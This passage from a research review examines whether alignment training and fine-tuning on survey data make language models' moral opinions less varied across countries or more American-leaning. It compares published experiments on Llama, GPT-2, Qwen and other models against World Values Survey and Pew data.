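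Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared four chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral with their base models. They used 245 questions from the same dataset that people in seven countries had answered. After alignment training, all four models' agreement with Americans rose relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but hardly changed relative to their agreement with people in Australia, Brazil or Germany.

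This result is harder to explain by lower entropy alone. Ryan and colleagues subtracted a model's agreement with the United States from its agreement with each other country. Narrower answers lower both figures, so much of their effect should cancel out. The remaining difference suggests that the models' preferred answers changed. American raters can't be the only cause of that change, because three of the four models were trained on preference ratings from GPT-4 instead of people.

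A biased reward doesn't always carry over to the model, either. The reward model used to train Starling, one of the four, scored 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on questions taken from Reddit. Ryan and colleagues found no sign of the same bias in Starling itself. Real training may stop well short of the optimum in the formula, or the other examples may have counteracted the bias.

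The shift towards American opinion is in the models' default answers, so it doesn't show that they describe Jordanians less accurately when a question names Jordan.

### Several views in one reply

A model might give a narrower range of answers because it has lost opinions, or only because it now puts several opinions into one reply. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue for the second explanation in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). In the terms the title borrows from Sorensen and colleagues, a model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people do, and Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in a single reply.

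Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. They collected five replies to each question from each model. The base model usually took one side, sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its replies to each question were more alike and about eleven times as long.

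The researchers then used a second set of 50 open-ended questions to look for content that the base model produced and the chat model left out. Replies with a lot of this content tended to be unhelpful, for example because they went off topic. In a further experiment, the researchers gave a base model suitable examples and hints about the content, and it produced replies very similar to the chat model's. On this account, alignment training selects and gathers answers that the base model could already give.

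*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this. It compares the internal activity of base and instruction-tuned models in seven matched settings, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Every base model already distinguished text about five kinds of moral concern from text about ordinary social norms. Instruction tuning strengthened or weakened these distinctions in ways that varied by family.

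The argument may not apply to moral survey questions. GPT-4, itself an aligned model, judged which replies were helpful. It might mark down a blunt statement that divorce is always wrong, even though many survey respondents would agree with it, and the removal of that opinion could then be counted as quality control. Many of the 434 questions also have a factual side, which makes a balanced summary easier to write than for abortion.

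A chatbot that would discuss both sides of divorce in a longer reply cannot do so when a survey asks for a single number. It may choose the middle of the scale, or whichever side it slightly favours. If it does this for every country, its ratings will differ less between countries than its longer replies would. Lake and colleagues could therefore be right about what the model can say without explaining the measured compression in its ratings.

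### Why better matches with the surveys don't settle it

Many aligned models do well when a prompt names a country, which suggests that alignment training doesn't destroy information about countries. In the correlation study of 20 models, GPT-4o and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma matched national averages far better than GPT-2. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from such results that both training approach and size affect how well a model matches those averages.

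These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment training. GPT-4o is much larger than GPT-2, was trained on more, and more recent, text, and gave direct ratings instead of log-probability scores. Gemma differs from GPT-2 in size, age and developer as well as instruction tuning. Some instruction-tuned Llama models did badly in the same study, so instruction tuning alone isn't enough for a model to do well.

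Another reason an aligned model might score higher without having learned anything about countries is that direct ratings require a model to understand the task and reply in the right form, which instruction tuning teaches. A base model may contain the same information about Malaysia but fail to produce a usable number. The comparison of prompts by Wedgwood and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because it included no base models.

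The opposite argument, that alignment makes models compress differences between countries, has the same weakness, because compression also appears without alignment training. At least four of the five small models in the variance study by Mohammadi and colleagues were base models, yet all five put countries closer together than the surveys did and leaned permissive. The scaling of such scores is uncertain and the models are old, but evidently neither the compression nor the permissive lean requires human raters.

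### The test that is missing

No published study seems to have compared how much one model's answers to the same moral questions vary between countries before and after alignment training. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measure something similar in *Aligned but Flattened*, comparing simulated people from different countries, but their "base" models had already been instruction-tuned.

Researchers could test this with existing models by asking the Llama 3.1 base model and the successive versions of Tulu 3 how people in 55 countries rate the 19 issues. All the models should receive the same plain-text prompt with a few answered examples, so that the base model understands the task. A second run with chat prompts would show how much the prompt format affects the answers. The researchers would also need to try several wordings, include a prompt that names no country, and report refusals for each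 issue.

For every country and issue, they should record the probabilities of all ten ratings. The average rating gives the model's estimate of the national average, and the standard deviation of these estimates across countries can be compared with the survey's. The probabilities also allow a more specific check. If preference training applies the same reward whatever the country, the formula implies that the log-odds between any two ratings, such as 10 and 1, should change by the same amount for every country. The possible results would look different:

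| What training did | Log-odds gaps between countries | Country ordering | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the same bonus for every country | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | All move in the same direction, with smaller gaps near the ends of the scale |
| Weakened the model's information about countries | Smaller | Worse | Closer together on most issues |
| Changed only the model's own-voice answers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged when the prompt names a country |
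| Made the model better at the task | Larger on issues that divide countries | Better | Closer to the survey |

The formula applies only from instruction tuning onwards, so the researchers would need to analyse the two stages separately. The largest changes so far have come in the first stage, for which there is no comparable prediction.

Ziaei's existing predictions could give a rough first measure of compression without a new experiment. They cover all four versions of the model, on homosexuality in 12 countries and wife-beating in 11. The measure would compare the standard deviation of the country averages before and after each training stage. It would be imperfect because the base model had a different prompt and because the descriptions of respondents included a broad indicator of their values that is partly based on the question about homosexuality. The wife-beating question doesn't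 have that second problem, and people's average answers to it do differ among these countries. Kenya's average, for example, is more than a point above Bangladesh's and Nigeria's on the ten-point scale.

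## Whether training on survey data restores the differences

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small specialised dataset, is another way to test what a model has already learned about countries. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on survey answers from 44 countries, not including Malaysia, and then ask it about Malaysia. If the model now places Malaysia correctly relative to other countries, it must be using something it learned before fine-tuning that ordinary prompts had failed to bring out. If it improves only for the 44 countries, it has only memorised their survey results.

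The model could also predict Malaysia's answers better without knowing anything about Malaysia, by learning from the 44 countries how acceptable people generally find each issue.

### GPT-2 and the justifiability items

Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2. They turned individual survey answers into sentences such as "A person in Malaysia believes getting a divorce is not justifiable". For ratings of 1 and 10, they kept the survey's own labels, "never justifiable" and "always justifiable". Ratings of 2 to 4 became "not justifiable", 5 and 6 became "somewhat justifiable", and 7 to 9 became "justifiable". To stop countries with large samples from dominating, they drew 100 answers at random for each country-issue pair. They then trained GPT-2 for one pass over the resulting 80,000 or so sentences.

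They repeated the experiment in three ways, holding out about a fifth of the pairs, the countries or the issues. The table shows the pooled correlation on the held-out data.

| Held out from training | World Values Survey, before | World Values Survey, after | Pew 2013, before | Pew 2013, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random country-issue pairs | 0.271 | 0.832 | 0.204 | 0.818 |
| Countries (11 and 8) | 0.225 | 0.759 | 0.055 | 0.764 |
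| Issues (4 and 2) | 0.286 | 0.508 | -0.146 | 0.733 |

When random country-issue pairs are left out of the training data, the data still include the same issue for most other countries and the same country on most other issues. The model can therefore do well by adding the country's general permissiveness to the average for the issue.

GPT-2's correlation of 0.759 for the 11 held-out countries doesn't show whether it learned to tell them apart. For each issue, the average answer across 44 countries typically differs from the worldwide mean by only about 0.04 on the scale from -1 to +1. If GPT-2 had learned those averages and repeated them for all 11 countries, it would have scored close to the issue-only baseline, which lies between 0.50 and 0.81 for the whole survey. GPT-2's actual correlation is within that range.

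Held-out issues are harder because the model has to predict from the wording alone how acceptable people find an act. Training on all 55 countries' answers on the other 15 issues helps only if the new issue follows the same pattern, and attitudes to violence or bribery don't follow attitudes to divorce. The scores also depend heavily on which issues the researchers held out. If the two Pew issues were contraceptives and affairs, for example, a model could reach a high correlation just by predicting that most people accept contraceptives and condemn affairs.

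Fine-tuning also made GPT-2 better at predicting which issues divide countries most. On the World Values Survey, the correlation rose from 0.579 to between 0.835 and 0.894, depending on which data was held out. The starting correlation is the same for all three ways of holding data out, so the comparison seems to cover all the survey data, including country-issue pairs that GPT-2 was trained on. Correlation also ignores scale, so the differences between countries could still have been much too small in the fine-tuned model.

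Training on survey data lowered GPT-2's agreement with English speakers' ratings of 100 acts from 0.80 to between 0.70 and 0.72, or to between 0.61 and 0.67 when the data were Pew's answers. The prompts for this test name no country, so data meant to teach the model differences between countries also changed its ratings when no country is specified. GPT-2 may have shifted towards world opinion, or it may have lost some information about acts that the surveys don't mention.

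GPT-2's scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus match the World Values Survey better, even without being trained on survey data.

### Training on whole distributions

More recent experiments train a model to reproduce the share of people choosing each answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did this with seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their prompt asks how someone from a given country would answer a question and lists the options. Training then reduces

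loss = Σ (human share × log(human share / model's probability))

where the sum runs over the options. The loss is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the human shares.

The training set covered 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. The researchers tested the models on eight African countries, on 11 countries with medium GDP, and on new questions about politics. They used the justifiability items to monitor training, so the published test results don't cover them.

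As a control, the researchers replaced the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the model's distribution is identical to the survey's.

| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions from training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
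| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, questions from training | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Countries from training, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

Most of the model's improvement came from learning how people in general answer such questions and how widely to spread its probabilities, rather than how countries differ. When the prompt named the wrong country, the model still kept about three-quarters of its gain on the African countries and familiar questions, and between 84% and 90% on new questions.

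The rest of the gain is the best evidence in these experiments that models have usable knowledge of countries. The training data contained no answers from Kenya or Egypt, so any advantage from naming the right country instead of a wrong one must come from what the model had learned earlier. Training also increased that advantage, from 0.002 to 0.035 for the Llama 3 base model on the African countries. The model apparently had information about these countries that it hardly used before training.

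The advantage is small, though. Comparing right names with wrong ones probably overstates how much the model gains over a predictor that ignores countries, because a model that answers for Kenya as if it were Sweden will usually do worse than one that gives the world average. Cao and colleagues also write that wrong names lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by 16.7% on average, but their published scores show a drop of only about 3%.

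One predictor tested ignores differences between countries and gives each African country the average answers of the training countries. It scored 0.509 on familiar questions, which is hard to believe. The fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0.826 with the wrong country in the prompt, and everything it learned from the survey came from those same training countries' answers. Their true average should score at least roughly as well.

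Training on a country's data gave Llama 3 no advantage on new questions for that country. It scored 0.777 for countries in the training set and 0.783 or 0.784 for the others, though the scores had been almost equal before training. Any general profile it learned of each training country, such as how permissive people there are, didn't help with questions about politics. All four Vicuna and Llama models did worse on new questions than on new countries, while the three Qwen models did about equally well on both.

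The training didn't restore the differences between countries. Cao and colleagues compared each model's answers for different countries on the same new question, and found them more alike than the real answers both before and after training. Training made the Llama 3 base model's answers slightly more varied, but it made the instruction-tuned version's answers, which had varied more at the start, less varied. A model's answers can therefore get closer to the survey's on average while differing less between countries.

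### Later tests on new questions

The method works better on some models than on others. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested it on 1,191 questions about global opinion, after training on 730 others. The figures are Jensen-Shannon distances from the real answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Country named, no survey training | After Cao and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|
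| Mistral 7B | 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.394 | 0.539 |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 0.406 | 0.314 |

Training helped three models and made one much worse. Wu and colleagues were testing a rival prompting method, which uses no survey answers. It has a model describe several points of view within each demographic group of a country, predicts an answer distribution for each, and averages them. The resulting distances ranged from 0.270 to 0.292. For every model except Mistral, this was better than training on hundreds of survey questions. The test used new questions but the same countries as the training data, so the comparison doesn't cover countries missing from that data.

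Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, needed much less data. They had an unmodified model answer as many invented characters, and weighted the characters so that their combined answers matched a population's on some questions. On the remaining questions, the weighted group was competitive with a model fine-tuned on surveys, using less than 3% of its training data. This suggests that a model can already produce much of the variety in people's opinions, and a few survey results are enough to find the right mixture. But the weights come from the population's answers, so the researchers would still need some survey results from Malaysia to predict the rest.

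### Side effects of the training

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used a similar method on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The dataset contained about 1,500 American opinion questions and the share of people who chose each option. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for the final test. On the test questions, the average distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model on the whole dataset.

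Jo got more than half of that improvement by adjusting only the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less even without changing their order. This reduced the distance to 0.17 without teaching the model anything about opinion. The experiment didn't compare countries, so it can't show whether the method restores differences between them.

Jo also trained separate versions of the model on single topics. Training on one topic nearly always brought answers on the others closer to people's, and some of the largest gains were between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. This helps explain why training can improve answers to held-out questions, but might not do so for an issue unlike those in the training set.

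The effects on other abilities were harder to predict. After the opinion training, the model did worse on general-knowledge questions in almost all of the 15 subjects shown, although its ordinary replies seemed unchanged. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Its general knowledge improved, but it told jokes without punchlines and cut off about a third of its stories. The model has only 1 billion parameters, so it may be easier to disturb than a large one. Still, researchers who fine-tune a chatbot on survey data would need to check its other abilities as well as its survey answers.

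### Does the training fix stereotypes in place?

One objection to survey training is that it teaches a model to treat a national average as everyone's opinion. Ramezani and Xu warn that someone could use their method to implant cultural stereotypes. The risk depends partly on what the training rewards. A model trained on individual answers to make a single best guess does well by always giving the most common answer.

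In Ziaei's results, training Tulu 3 on 15 World Values Survey questions, including the one on divorce, raised its correct predictions on six other questions from 49.7% to 57.9%. However, the spread of its answers within countries fell from 64% to 50% of the real spread. In Nigeria, the spread was only 11% of the real one, although the descriptions of respondents contained enough information to support about 31%. All the test countries were also in the training data, so these results don't show how the model would perform on other countries.

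Rewarding popular answers doesn't solve the problem. Ziaei rewarded each answer by the share of people in the country who chose it, divided by the share who chose the most common answer. If 60% choose one answer and 40% another, a model that always gives the first earns 1. A model that copies the 60–40 split earns 0.87 on average, so the reward favours always giving the most common answer. With this reward, the spread of Qwen 3.5's answers fell from 73% to 21% of the spread in the survey data. Cao and colleagues' loss avoids this fault because it is lowest when the model copies the split.

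Training does not always reduce the spread. When Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 directly on respondents' answers, the share of answers on homosexuality that it predicted correctly rose from 9.9% to 60.6%, and the spread rose from 68% to 75%. That question was unusually easy, though, because the respondents' descriptions partly revealed the answer.

Training can also correct one country at another's expense. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained the Polish model Bielik on survey answers from the five demographic groups it described worst. This reduced the model's misfit on a held-out question about the importance of God by 16.8%, but the groups it described worst were now older Chinese people instead of older Americans. Americans rate God as far more important than Chinese respondents do, so the training may simply have made Bielik's answers more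 religious for everyone.

Even a model that reproduces survey answers well may not understand the culture better. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of a model on World Values Survey data for ten cultures, then tested how well each version identified offensive messages from all ten. If the training had taught cultural differences that matter for this task, each version should have done best on messages from its own culture. But for Llama 3.1, a culture's own version reached on average only 76% of the best version's score on that culture's messages. Judging offensive language is very different from rating the morality of divorce, so this result suggests a limit on what survey training can be used for, but it doesn't show that the survey answers were wrong.

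Survey data can also correct stereotypes, such as GPT-3's overestimate of how much people in poorer countries accept violence. Training on full distributions of answers has the added benefit of showing that people within every country disagree. Such training makes most sense for a separate forecasting tool, which is how Cao and colleagues describe their models. In a general assistant, it could change the moral advice given to people who never asked about a country.

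Outdated averages are harder to fix. A model trained on Pew's 2013 data would learn some opinions that have since changed, such as Kenyans' disapproval of divorce. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that the surveys can't be used to predict how norms will change. Neither their sentences nor Cao and colleagues' prompts include the survey year, so the model learns each answer as a lasting fact about the country. Researchers could add the year and train on several survey waves, then test the model on a later one.
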